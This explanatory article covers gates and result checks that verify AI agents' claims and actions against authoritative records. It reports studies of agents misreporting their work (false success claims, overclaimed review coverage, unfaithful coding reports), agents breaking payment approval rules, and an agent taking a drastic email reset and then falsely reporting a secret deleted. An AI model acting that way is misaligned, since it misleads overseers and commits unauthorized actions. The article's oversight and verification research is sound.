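# Checking AI agents' actions against authoritative system state in multi-agent systems

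## How agents' claims, proposals and committed actions differ

When AI agents act for people, checking against authoritative state means that a component other than the agent looks up the relevant facts in the authoritative record for them. It does this before and after an action such as a payment, deletion or deployment. The practice matters most when several agents share a task, because each relies largely on what the others have written. One agent may write that a manager approved a purchase, another that the tests passed or that a file is gone. The system treats these statements, and every action an agent requests, as unverified, however plausible they seem. Many of the techniques are decades old and come from databases and distributed systems. The newer difficulty is that the requests now come from language models, which produce only text.

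### From text to action

A model depends on other software to send an email or change a row in a database. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. It is a program wrapped around the model that scans its output for special markers, checks permissions, runs the requested operation and returns the result. The request is a tool call, which names a tool, such as one that issues payments, and supplies arguments, such as an amount and a payee. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code (or Anthropic's servers, for a few tools such as web search) runs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The model then writes its next output, and the exchange repeats until it produces a final answer or something else stops the loop.

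An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that can change things outside its own text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) says that agents perform actions as well as describe them. This is true of the model, harness and tools together, but the model alone only produces text. It can write "I have updated the record", or it can write a tool call that would update the record. The sentence doesn't change the record, and the tool call changes it only if the harness runs it.

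For larger jobs, developers put one agent, called an orchestrator, in charge of others, called subagents. The orchestrator hands out work and collects the subagents' reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings.

In Anthropic's software kit for building multi-agent systems, a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation. Its tool calls and their results stay in that conversation, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. This keeps the orchestrator's own conversation short, but an orchestrator that receives the report "all tests pass" does not see the test output. Recent versions of the kit scan the returned message for text that imitates system instructions, but they do not check whether the message is true.

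### A $100 reimbursement

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a $100 expense reimbursement that the authoritative record lists as not approved. Suppose that this record is a finance database and that three agents handle the expense. A gathering agent has to obtain the manager's approval, a relay agent forwards the outcome, and a payment agent can call the payment tool. The gathering agent writes "the expense is approved" despite the database entry. Perhaps it misread the manager's reply, mistook the approval of another expense for approval of this one, or read a document in which somebody had planted an instruction. The relay agent forwards the sentence unchanged.

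That sentence is a claim. Whether it is true depends on the database, and the approval field doesn't change even if all three agents write it. When the payment agent responds with a tool call to pay $100, the call is a proposal, and no money has moved yet. The action is committed when the payment system carries out the proposal and the ledger changes. The payment agent then writes "paid", which is another claim, usually called a self-report because it is about the agent's own work.

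Agents can propose many actions that are never committed. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave four models 48 tasks in which the proof accompanying an approval was invalid, and placed a fixed check in front of the tool. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super 120B in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests. Only the request rates are a finding about the models, because the check was built to reject every invalid proof. Counting only completed actions would have given all four models the same rating, even though two of them requested the action on an invalid approval about half the time.

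An agent's report can also differ from the action it committed. Shapira and colleagues describe an example from a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of live agents. Somebody asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some back and forth, it reset its local mail setup, which cut off its access to the account, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

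Some workflow software tracks similar stages in its data. In *XFlow* (2026), a system for programming multi-agent workflows, a value moves from unknown to proposed, then to validated and finally to committed, and later stages of the workflow may rely on it only once it is committed. Validated means that the value has passed structural checks, and a well-formed "approved: yes" would pass those even if it were false. The workflow's own records can therefore show the value as committed while the finance database still lists the expense as not approved.

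### Acting on messages, or on the record

In a message-based design, each agent accepts what the previous one wrote. The relay agent accepts the approval from the gathering agent, and the payment agent accepts it from the relay agent. The tool then pays, and the agents report "paid" back to the requester. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, even though $100 has gone to an unapproved expense.

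*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a similar case, in which one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The sender adds that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund tests passed and that it fetched the order from the shop's server. The receiving agent has only the sender's word for all of this. Securing the connection does not help, because it proves who sent the message but not whether the sender's claims are true. Once one agent accepts a false claim, every later agent takes it as a premise. Ghosh assembled 926 messages, 712 of them false, and found that a receiver using plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepts all 712 false ones. This result reflects the protocol more than any model, because A2A specifies how to frame, address and deliver a message but not how a receiver might check its contents.

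One might hope that a more careful payment agent would solve the problem. The way Zhu and colleagues built their tasks shows why care alone cannot. They made each task in two versions that differ only in the hidden state, so that the approval is real in one and false in the other while the agent's input is identical. Then the agent's chance of proposing the payment must be the same in both:

P(propose | approved) = P(propose | not approved)

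A more cautious model turns away more employees who have genuine approvals as well as more who do not. To tell them apart, the system needs information that is not in the message.

Letting the agent look up the approval supplies that information, but the agent may still act against it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, requires agents to obtain approval through a review queue before they carry out certain financial actions. On nine audited tasks, agents broke the approval rule in 17 of the 64 attempts that executed an action with Gemini, 13 of 63 with Sol, 11 of 61 with Opus and none of 67 with Grok. Five of the Sol cases were payments $20.47 too low. In one Gemini attempt, the agent read its revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when the authorised amount was $43,650.

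In a record-based design, therefore, something other than the acting agent reads the record and makes the decision. The system checks the finance database before paying and the ledger afterwards, in a cycle of five steps: propose, precondition check, commit, result check and report.

The payment agent **proposes** a payment by emitting a tool call that names the expense, the payee and $100. The harness passes the call to a gate, which is code outside the model and the only component that can commit the payment. At this point, it does no harm if the agent worked from old information. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) allows an agent to prepare a proposal from an outdated snapshot (an earlier copy of the record), provided only an authoritative service can put the proposal into effect.

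In a precondition check, the gate reads the database. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines when a commit is unsafe. An agent reads a state s₀ and proposes an action, but the authoritative state immediately before execution, s*, may differ from s₀. The commit is unsafe if the action's precondition Φ is false in s*, or if the action's effect already holds and executing it would duplicate that effect. For the reimbursement, Φ requires an approval of this expense, for this payee and this amount, and the clause about duplicates covers an expense that the company has already paid. Whether the commit is unsafe does not depend on what the agent believes. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the same separation, noting that an agent's internal belief gives it no privileged access to the live state.

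A gate of the kind Zheng and colleagues study can return commit, block or defer (leave the decision to a person). Here it blocks the action. Salas has the service return a machine-readable reason so that the agent can start again from current information, and there is some evidence that agents use such information well. After 257 refusals in the experiment described above, Zhu and colleagues gave the models a fresh copy of the authoritative state, and the models chose a safe next step every time. This result shows how the models respond to correction, but not whether they could have spotted the problem themselves, because they had already been given the correct information.

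The cycle ends here for the unapproved expense, and the report should be that nobody has paid it because no approval is on record. To follow the remaining steps, suppose the manager approves the expense the next morning, the database records the approval, and the payment agent proposes the payment again.

**Commit.** Once the check passes, the system makes the payment using credentials that none of the agents holds. If an agent had its own login to the payment service, it could bypass the check, and the earlier steps would protect nothing. The condition that no such route exists is called complete mediation. Salas also divides commitment into three steps: the service records its decision with a unique identifier for the payment, sends the instruction to the outside processor, and only then issues a completion receipt. For a short while the payment is authorised but has not yet happened, so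 an "accepted" status does not mean that the payment has been made.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) explains why a **result check**, a second reading of the system state after an action, is useful even when the payment tool has answered "success". The paper describes a tool call by the action a, the response r that the agent receives, and the state of the world before and after, S and S′. An agent can rely on r only if r faithfully reflects the change from S to S′, and on real networks it often doesn't. For example, a payment may go through while the reply gets lost. If the agent takes the silence for failure and tries again, the employee is paid twice and receives $200.

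Their remedy is to read the state directly and return true, false or unknown for whether the intended effect occurred. An unknown result calls for waiting and reading again, and only a false result permits another attempt. The check has to cover the whole intended effect. A new row in the ledger is not enough if it has the wrong amount or belongs to another expense.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the checks before and after a tool call into a single contract, written {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must hold before tool t runs, and the postcondition Q must hold before the result enters the system's store of trusted facts. If Q fails, the store stays unchanged. But Q examines what the tool returned, so a well-formed but false report of success could satisfy it. A fresh reading of the ledger catches this error.

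**Report.** The system now derives "paid" from the result check and does not need the payment agent's report. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, a separate checker starts when the working agent declares that it has finished. The checker has the original instruction and can inspect the machine but not edit anything. It looks for the result in the saved spreadsheet or calendar and can send the agent back to fix a gap up to three times. It never sees the agent's message history or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. Anthropic similarly advises judging agents that change stored data over many turns by the final state rather than by each step.

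### When the check itself is wrong

The record-based design still relies on a verifier to give the verdict, which may be fixed code, a generated program, another model or a person. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier passes something wrong. For example, the gate lets the $100 through although the expense has no approval, perhaps because the gate's author wrote a rule for the amount and forgot the approval field. A false rejection occurs when the verifier refuses something right. If the manager approved the expense this morning but the gate reads last night's copy of the database, an employee with a valid claim goes unpaid.

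Zheng and colleagues calculate the false acceptance rate as a share of the proposals that would be unsafe to execute, not of all proposals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reimbursement requests lack approval and a gate lets 10 of those 50 through. Only 1% of all requests end in a wrongful payment, but the false acceptance rate is 20%, which is the figure that matters if unapproved requests become more common. The rate is of little use without the share of safe proposals that the gate blocks, since a gate that blocks everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but also stops every legitimate payment.

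After the payment, the same two errors have different consequences. A false acceptance by the result check means that a payment is treated as complete when the money never arrived. A false rejection can send the money twice, because the check may read the ledger before the new entry is visible, report the payment as failed and trigger a retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues guard against this by attaching an identifier to each payment so that the receiving system can recognise a repeated request, but not every outside service supports these identifiers.

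Whether checking the record is worthwhile depends on which record is authoritative for a given question, how often agents' own reports are false, whether every action can be made to pass through a gate before it takes effect, and how long a reading stays accurate before the state changes. It also depends on what a check of the result can catch, what approval by other agents adds, and how often the verifiers are wrong.

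## What makes a record authoritative

Authoritative state is the record or condition that settles a particular question, so a record that is authoritative for one question may be only a hint for another. For example, a company's payment ledger settles whether the company has booked a payment to a supplier, but whether the goods arrived depends on what is in the warehouse.

A company's ledger can hardly be wrong about which payments the company has booked, because booking a payment means entering it in the ledger. A stock list, however, only describes what is in the warehouse, so it may contain errors. The authoritative state is the warehouse itself, and somebody can check the list against the shelves.

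Security researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed the Clark-Wilson model, a set of rules for protecting business data from fraud and error. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989) describes a meeting that examined the model later that year. One working group suggested choosing a "reality domain", the part of the world that a system has to match. If the domain is a keypunch operator, who types information into the computer, the test is whether the operator typed it correctly. Checking whether the operator received the right information requires a wider domain. Similarly, in the $100 reimbursement example, the finance database settles whether an approval is on record, but not whether the employee bought the train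 ticket.

### Live state, snapshot and belief

In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu distinguish three things. The live state, s*, is the actual state of the external systems at a given moment. The snapshot, s, is what can be seen of them by the controller, the software that decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent's belief, ŝ, is what the agent takes to be the case.

A snapshot usually leaves several live states possible. He and Yu write γ(s) for the set of states that fit the snapshot s, and they require the real one to be among them:

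s* ∈ γ(s)

Suppose the gate reads at 9:00 that the manager has approved the $100. At 9:05, that reading is consistent with the approval still standing and with the manager having withdrawn it at 9:03. For a snapshot s, γ(s) is the set of all states consistent with it, and He and Yu count an action as safe only if every result it could have from any of those states is acceptable. They reject a snapshot that fits no possible state, because γ(s) would be empty and any action would pass as safe. The set also depends on a model of what can change. If the model omits the fact that managers can withdraw approvals, γ(s) is too small and an unsafe payment can look safe.

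The agent's belief gives it no special access to s* and can lag behind even data the agent already holds. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes 30 runs of a workflow in which a requirement changed after planning began. In 15 runs, the agent carrying out the plan held the revised requirement but still took the wrong action because the plan was based on the old one. In 10 others, it acted correctly despite the outdated plan. The researchers defined this count after inspecting the runs. They found only 3 cases using the measure they had fixed in advance, obsolete data in the agent's own memory. The frequency is therefore tentative, but the 15 cases are one more reason for a gate to check the proposed action itself.

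### Four conditions

A gate or a result check can treat a record as authoritative for a question if the record meets four conditions:

- The agent under check cannot change the record merely by asserting something.
- The record covers the question.
- The record is current enough for the decision.
- The record is the source and not a copy.

Auditors apply similar tests to a company's accounts. *AS 1105*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and original documents above photocopies. The relevance of evidence depends partly on when the auditor runs the test. An auditor cannot conclude whether a control works just by asking the company's staff.

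The words "by assertion" matter because agents routinely change records through their actions. A payment agent changes the ledger whenever a payment it proposed goes through. The ledger remains authoritative if the entry comes from the payment itself rather than from the agent's statement that the payment happened. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, makes this distinction in its evidence labels. A file read or a screenshot taken after the action can count as "attested". The agent's completion message and a screenshot taken before the action, showing what the agent was about to do, are only "asserted". Asserted evidence can direct the search, but it cannot by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

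Even a protected record can contain a part that the agent wrote. In Ghosh's message protocol PCM, agents' tool calls pass through a signing service that the agents don't control, but each agent chooses the names of its own calls. A receiver that relied on those names could mistake a signed report for a signed execution, so receivers have to read the record's type from fields that the service fills in.

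It is easy to misjudge whether a record covers the question, because a check can read genuine state that is irrelevant to it. In Sun and colleagues' example of an edited document, the action log shows that the agent attempted an edit and the screen shows the new text, but only the saved file shows whether the text persisted. Similarly, a genuine approval of the employee's previous expense would not show whether the $100 expense was approved.

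How current a record must be depends on how fast the answer can change. A year-old copy of an employee's date of birth is good enough, but an approval copied last night may have been withdrawn since. Tracing a statement to a real source does not show that the statement is still current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gives the example of an agent's memory M, derived from a record S₀ that a newer record S₁ later replaces. The link from M to S₀ remains correct, but M is out of date once S₁ withdraws what M states.

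Copies can become outdated, lose detail or change in transit. When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, such as a bank statement, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to find out how the company received and handled it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls that would prevent this. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An agent that pastes a database row into its message is also passing on information it could have changed, so the gate should read the database itself.

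Several copies of one source can also be mistaken for several sources. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, traces each memory entry back to its original sources. It counts two entries as independent only if each has at least one accepted source and they have no sources in common, so five summaries of one email count as one source.

### Hard cases

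A status field that the agent fills in is a self-report, even when it is stored in a database, so it is authoritative only for what the agent reported. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a supervisor database. The entry looks like a record because it is structured and stored outside the conversation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) notes that two of the four agent designs write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the outcome. The other two sometimes write "fail", but many of their "success" entries are also wrong.

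In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu express the general point as two implications that do not hold for a stored claim v:

Admitted(v) ⇏ True(v)

Authenticated(v) ⇏ True(v)

A claim can be false even if the store has admitted it and someone has proved who wrote it. In one described example, an agent reads an untrusted document containing the claim that the user prefers public disclosure. The agent summarizes this in the user's profile, and in a later session it tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." A claim without support may still be true, so a system that refuses to rely on it should not record it as false.

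An audit trail can have the same defect. On a live platform with 19 agents, a coordinating account broadcast announcements, marked PASS, that it had fixed faults in the code, and these served as the audit trail. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, compared ten of them with the code and could not confirm four at the stated location. This is weak evidence about how often agents misreport, because one of the authors operated the announcing account and the relevant code turned up elsewhere in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the code was in the files they had searched, and they could not reconstruct why the announcement had failed their check. The log established what the account had announced, but confirming that the fixes existed still required reading the code.

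A cache is a copy of the live system's data kept for speed, so it fails the condition that the record be the source. It may still be good enough if its delay has a known limit. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about company data, simulates a business day by day and writes every change to an append-only ledger. When refreshes are scheduled, the interval between them limits how stale an answer can be, however old the cache is. A cache that refreshes every hour is at most an hour behind. That is fine for an office address, but if an approval is withdrawn at 9:03, a gate that reads the cache could keep allowing payments until the 10:00 refresh.

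A record can meet all four conditions and still be false. Suppose a cold store's thermometer signs each reading but is badly calibrated. Its readings would have valid signatures but give the wrong temperature. The conditions exclude errors that come from an agent's assertions, from irrelevant or outdated data, and from copying, but they do not exclude measurement errors.

In the notation above, the live state has fallen outside γ(s). A controller that allows for an error of two degrees either way considers a larger set of possible states, so it will refuse more actions. A second thermometer may expose the fault, but He and Yu concede that comparing sources detects only some discrepancies and cannot repair arbitrary coordinated falsehoods.

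A system of record can contain data-entry errors. Suppose a clerk types $1,000 for an expense that the manager approved at $100. The gate then blocks the correct $100 payment and allows a $1,000 one. Checks inside the computer may miss the error, since the books can still balance with the wrong figure.

The Clark-Wilson model therefore includes a periodic verification procedure separate from normal transactions. The working group's example for an inventory system includes both balancing the figures and counting the items in the storeroom. The group also wanted the controlled domain to be wide enough for staff to correct an error before it leaves. The clerk's extra zero is easy to fix before the bank sends the money but may be impossible to fix afterwards. Until someone corrects the entry, the payment agent should report the discrepancy and the gate should keep blocking the $100. If an agent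 could overrule the database whenever it was confident the database was wrong, its assertion would again decide the payment.

When two systems of record could disagree, a company can decide in advance which one prevails for which question, for example the finance database for approvals and the personnel system for bank details. Without such a ranking, taking the latest entry or a majority vote hides the disagreement without resolving it. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which three agents read the same notice about a software vulnerability. Two recorded that exploitation was "confirmed", and one recorded "unknown". A majority vote produced "confirmed", and the policy then required an immediate patch, although the benchmark's answer was to abstain because the evidence conflicted.

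Their alternative marks the field as conflicting and lets the gate work out whether the conflict matters. Let C(s) be every way of filling the unresolved fields in state s, and let π be the policy that assigns an action to each complete state. The possible actions are then

Act(s) = {π(c) : c ∈ C(s)}

and the gate acts only if this set has exactly one member. Suppose the finance database lists the $100 as travel and the expense app lists it as meals. If the policy pays approved expenses in every category, the payment goes ahead. If the two systems disagree about the approval itself, one possible value leads to payment and another to refusal, so the gate abstains and somebody has to investigate.

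On 36 recorded cases, 12 of which called for abstention, this rule led to no wrong actions, while the majority vote led to one. Letting the last entry win led to between two and four, depending only on the order in which the entries arrived. Because it was more cautious, the gate decided 17 of the 24 cases that had a definite answer, compared with 20 under the majority vote. These differences are too small to show how the gate and the majority vote would compare elsewhere. The sources in this test were agents' readings of one text rather than two databases, although the gate's logic would be the same.

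No database records whether a literature summary is fair, and no later event will settle it. Clark and Wilson met a similar limit with forecasts of weather and elections, which nobody can compare with reality until the forecast period has passed. They suggested that their model may work best where there is an external reality to check against.

Parts of the task do have a record. A checker can look up whether each cited paper exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. Sun and colleagues divide a task into requirements and mark each as met, unmet or unknown. When their checker has access to the live machine, it abstains if no mandatory requirement is unmet but at least one remains unknown. A system that handled the summary this way could confirm the citations and leave open whether the summary is fair. A person or another model can then give an opinion on fairness, which the system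 should label as a judgment.

### Whether trust only moves elsewhere

A sceptic can object that calling a record authoritative does not remove the need for trust. The gate now relies on the finance database instead of the payment agent, and therefore on the clerks, administrators and software behind the database. The faulty thermometer and the clerk's extra zero both support this objection. A commentator made a similar point to Clark and Wilson, observing that their verification procedure is necessary only because they do not trust the rest of their method, and they agreed that this was true as a practical matter.

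Checking an agent's message against a record shifts trust to a source that has fewer writers and a history people can inspect. The message can contain anything the model generates, and anyone who can add text to the agent's input can influence it. Under the Clark-Wilson rules, people can change trusted data only through approved procedures and with authorization, and the system logs every operation. Shan and colleagues allowed only one role to write the shared evidence, and their software blocked all 72 attempted writes by roles without permission. A fixed rule should block every such write, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. In practice, having a single writer and a log makes it easier for an investigator to trace a wrong entry.

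A record is more trustworthy when separate procedures protect it. Clark and Wilson point out that if normal controls and a periodic check both protect the data, somebody has to subvert both to hide an error. The procedures should also use different methods. The working group regarded two people typing in the same data as a weak safeguard, and two people reaching the same result by different methods as a much stronger one.

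The reply fails when the authorized writer just copies what agents assert. If the gathering agent wrongly writes "the expense is approved" and a clerk or script therefore enters "approved", the database contains a false entry despite having one writer and a complete log. The design of Shan and colleagues has this weakness because its single writer assembles the record from agents' proposals. If all three agents misread the notice in the same way, the gate receives a unanimous value and treats it as known. Their guarantee explicitly excludes fabricated values and a compromised writer.

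It also fails if an agent obtains the writer's credentials, or if users can edit the log. The workshop's group on auditing insisted that the logging mechanism and its storage need their own protection, so some trust in the underlying system is always necessary. A second procedure adds little if it draws on the first, as when staff "count" the stock by copying numbers from the stock list. To check whether the reply holds for a particular record, one can trace an entry back to its source. The record has a basis outside the agents if the source is a bank transfer or a manager's own login, but is just a stored claim if the source is a sentence that an agent wrote.

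## Why an agent's own report does not settle what happened

An agent's report on its own work can be wrong in several ways, and different evidence exposes each of them. Suppose an agent has to check 40 receipts against the expense policy and then pay the $100 reimbursement. It might end with any of these statements:

| Kind of report | What the agent writes | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
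| False success | "The $100 is paid." | The ledger has no such payment. |
| Overclaim | "I checked all 40 receipts." | The agent's own tool calls opened 25. |
| Omission | A list of problem receipts, with nothing about how many it read | The agent's own tool calls opened 25. |
| Honest failure | "The payment service refused the request, so I could not pay." | The ledger has no such payment. |
| Hallucination | "The policy allows $150 for dinner." | The policy in the agent's input allows $80. |

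Advani identifies a false success by comparing the agent's claim of completion with the state of the environment, which here means the ledger. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the agent's final response with the agent's own context, which is the text given to the model, including the results of its tool calls. The response is an overclaim if it asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that evidence in that context contradicts.

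Overclaiming and false success can occur separately. An agent that says it ran the tests when it didn't is overclaiming, even if the code works. If a payment service returns "success" but the money never reaches the ledger, an agent that repeats that result reports a false success, even though nothing in its own record contradicts it. Hallucination is the broader term for statements that conflict with the model's input or with facts about the world, whether or not they concern the agent's work.

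Each of these definitions compares what an agent says with a record, without requiring an intent to deceive. A check therefore works the same way whether the agent misread a reply, lost track of a long job, or learned in training to report confidently.

### The secret that stayed in the mailbox

In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash wrongly reported an email as deleted, a false success that would not be clear from the agent's own record. A researcher who was not Ash's owner had asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash suggested weaker measures, then described resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option, which the researcher approved twice.

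The reset removed only the mail setup on Ash's own machine, which the owner later had to reinstall by hand. Anyone reading the log of Ash's actions would have found a drastic command that ran as described. To find out whether the email was gone, they would have had to check the mailbox on the provider's server. This is a single case from a study that was designed to find failures and did not estimate how often they occur.

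### How often agents report success after failing

Advani analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents from eight model families handle simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares each run's final state with the state the task required. By this test, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message, using one set of search patterns for claims of completion and another for admissions of failure or handoffs to a human. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages matched both sets or neither. The patterns could misclassify an agent that truthfully reports one refund but fails at another part of the task. However, they agreed with human labels in 91.5% of the 200 cases Advani checked.

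False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the system's state. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state. Advani hypothesizes that having a second party who can check makes false reports of success less common. The comparison is not a controlled test of this, because the domains involve different kinds of task. Only one domain had such a second party, it produced just 15 false successes, and telecom troubleshooting may end in a transfer to a human more often for unrelated reasons.

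False successes made up between 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes it mostly explained why the action should have worked instead of verifying that it had.

Advani's count on AppWorld covers only the two agent designs that sometimes report "fail". In 75.8% of their 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent reported "success". Because the status is an explicit label, the count does not depend on anyone's reading of the agent's prose. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%), so an easy task is no reason to skip the check.

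These percentages are all shares of failures. False successes make up about 6% of all tau2-bench runs. If the agents also announced completion in every successful run, about 7 in 100 of their announcements were false. An orchestrator cannot easily tell whether a given announcement is true, and other models that read the full transcripts were also poor at this.

### Reviews that stop early

In customer service, an agent can fail without having any sign of it in its context. An agent is better placed to know how much of a long job it has done, which Smyth and colleagues tested with OverclaimBench. The benchmark consists of five file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each review involves at least 100 files and is sized to fit within the models' context windows. The prompt asks the agent to state how it scoped its review.

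Software then checked the tool results and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared there, a lenient standard. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's report and the list of untouched files and judged whether the report claimed complete coverage, disclosed the gap or omitted it.

Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. The first two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

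Agents touched every file in only 366 runs. Even if all 366 reports claimed completeness, that claim was true in at most 366 of 775 cases, or 47%.

The files contained planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success when it fails. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew that the remaining files still needed review.

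The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### When subagents do the reading

A second experiment by Smyth and colleagues applies directly to orchestrators. Six models, three from the Claude family and three from the GPT-5.6 family, each did the same five reviews 20 times under each of two instructions, for a total of 1,200 runs. One instruction told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine their findings itself. The other told it to do everything alone. The agents followed the instruction in every run. A file counted as touched if the orchestrator or a subagent had read from it.

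| Result | Working alone (600 runs) | Using subagents (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading, including omissions | 80.7% | 93.8% |

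Delegation improved the work. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. But the number of honest admissions fell much more steeply, from 66 to 12. A reader of an orchestrator's report is therefore more likely to get a complete review, but will rarely be warned if it has a gap.

Delegation changed which reviews were incomplete, so the rise from 80.7% to 93.8% does not prove that delegation makes an agent less candid. The two percentages describe different sets of reviews, and the gaps that remained with delegation may have been smaller and easier to overlook. The rise also came mostly from the Claude models. For Claude Fable 5, the misleading share went from 64.9% of 57 incomplete reviews to 100% of 22. The GPT models were above 90% under both instructions.

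One possible cause, which the experiment did not test, is that an orchestrator usually sees only a subagent's final message. If a subagent skips three files and writes "all reviewed", the orchestrator can pass on the error because it has no way to notice it. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted by Smyth and colleagues).

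### Reports from real coding sessions

Benchmark tasks are chosen to be difficult, so the rates measured on them may not hold in everyday work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from developers' conversations with coding agents about work on public software projects. One author compared each report with the session log, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the log contradicted or did not support, in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained a single such claim and 57 contained three or more.

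In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often when the agent had also done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository. Another agent reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but the health result belonged to the previous version. The test and health results were real, but they didn't establish what the agents had reported.

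Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a claim. These cases include only errors that somebody noticed and the agent admitted, so they are weak evidence about errors that went unnoticed.

Severe cases are much rarer. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some of these agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, a claim that a multi-agent system may treat as permission to continue.

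A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports compared with the full record of what it did. They generated 4,799 questions from the records of 37 coding tasks, on topics such as failed attempts, open risks and decisions. A model answered 92.7% correctly when it read the full record and 52.0% when it read only the reports, a gap of 40.7 percentage points. The gap at the end was still 34.8 points for 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the repair.

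In one session on the web framework Django, the agent identified a risk that, with certain custom user accounts, a password change followed by access from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. This risk appeared in the session record but not in the agent's reports. More often, the report mentioned the matter but gave too little detail. Two human annotators placed 55.4% and 59.2% of the missing information in this category.

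Some of the 40.7-point gap is inevitable, because a report is supposed to be shorter than a log and the questions came from the log, so the figure is not an error rate. But the gap was still 36.1 points for 125 questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so they had the information. A supervisor who relied on the reports, however, would often not have known what to ask.

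### How one agent's report becomes another's premise

A human developer who doubts a report can open the application and look. An agent further along a chain often has only the report, and it then writes its own report based on that one. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent was investigating why an audio player was silent. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component *might* not be receiving any sound. The agent's final report dropped the "might" and stated as fact that the component carries no audio data, although the tests had not isolated the cause.

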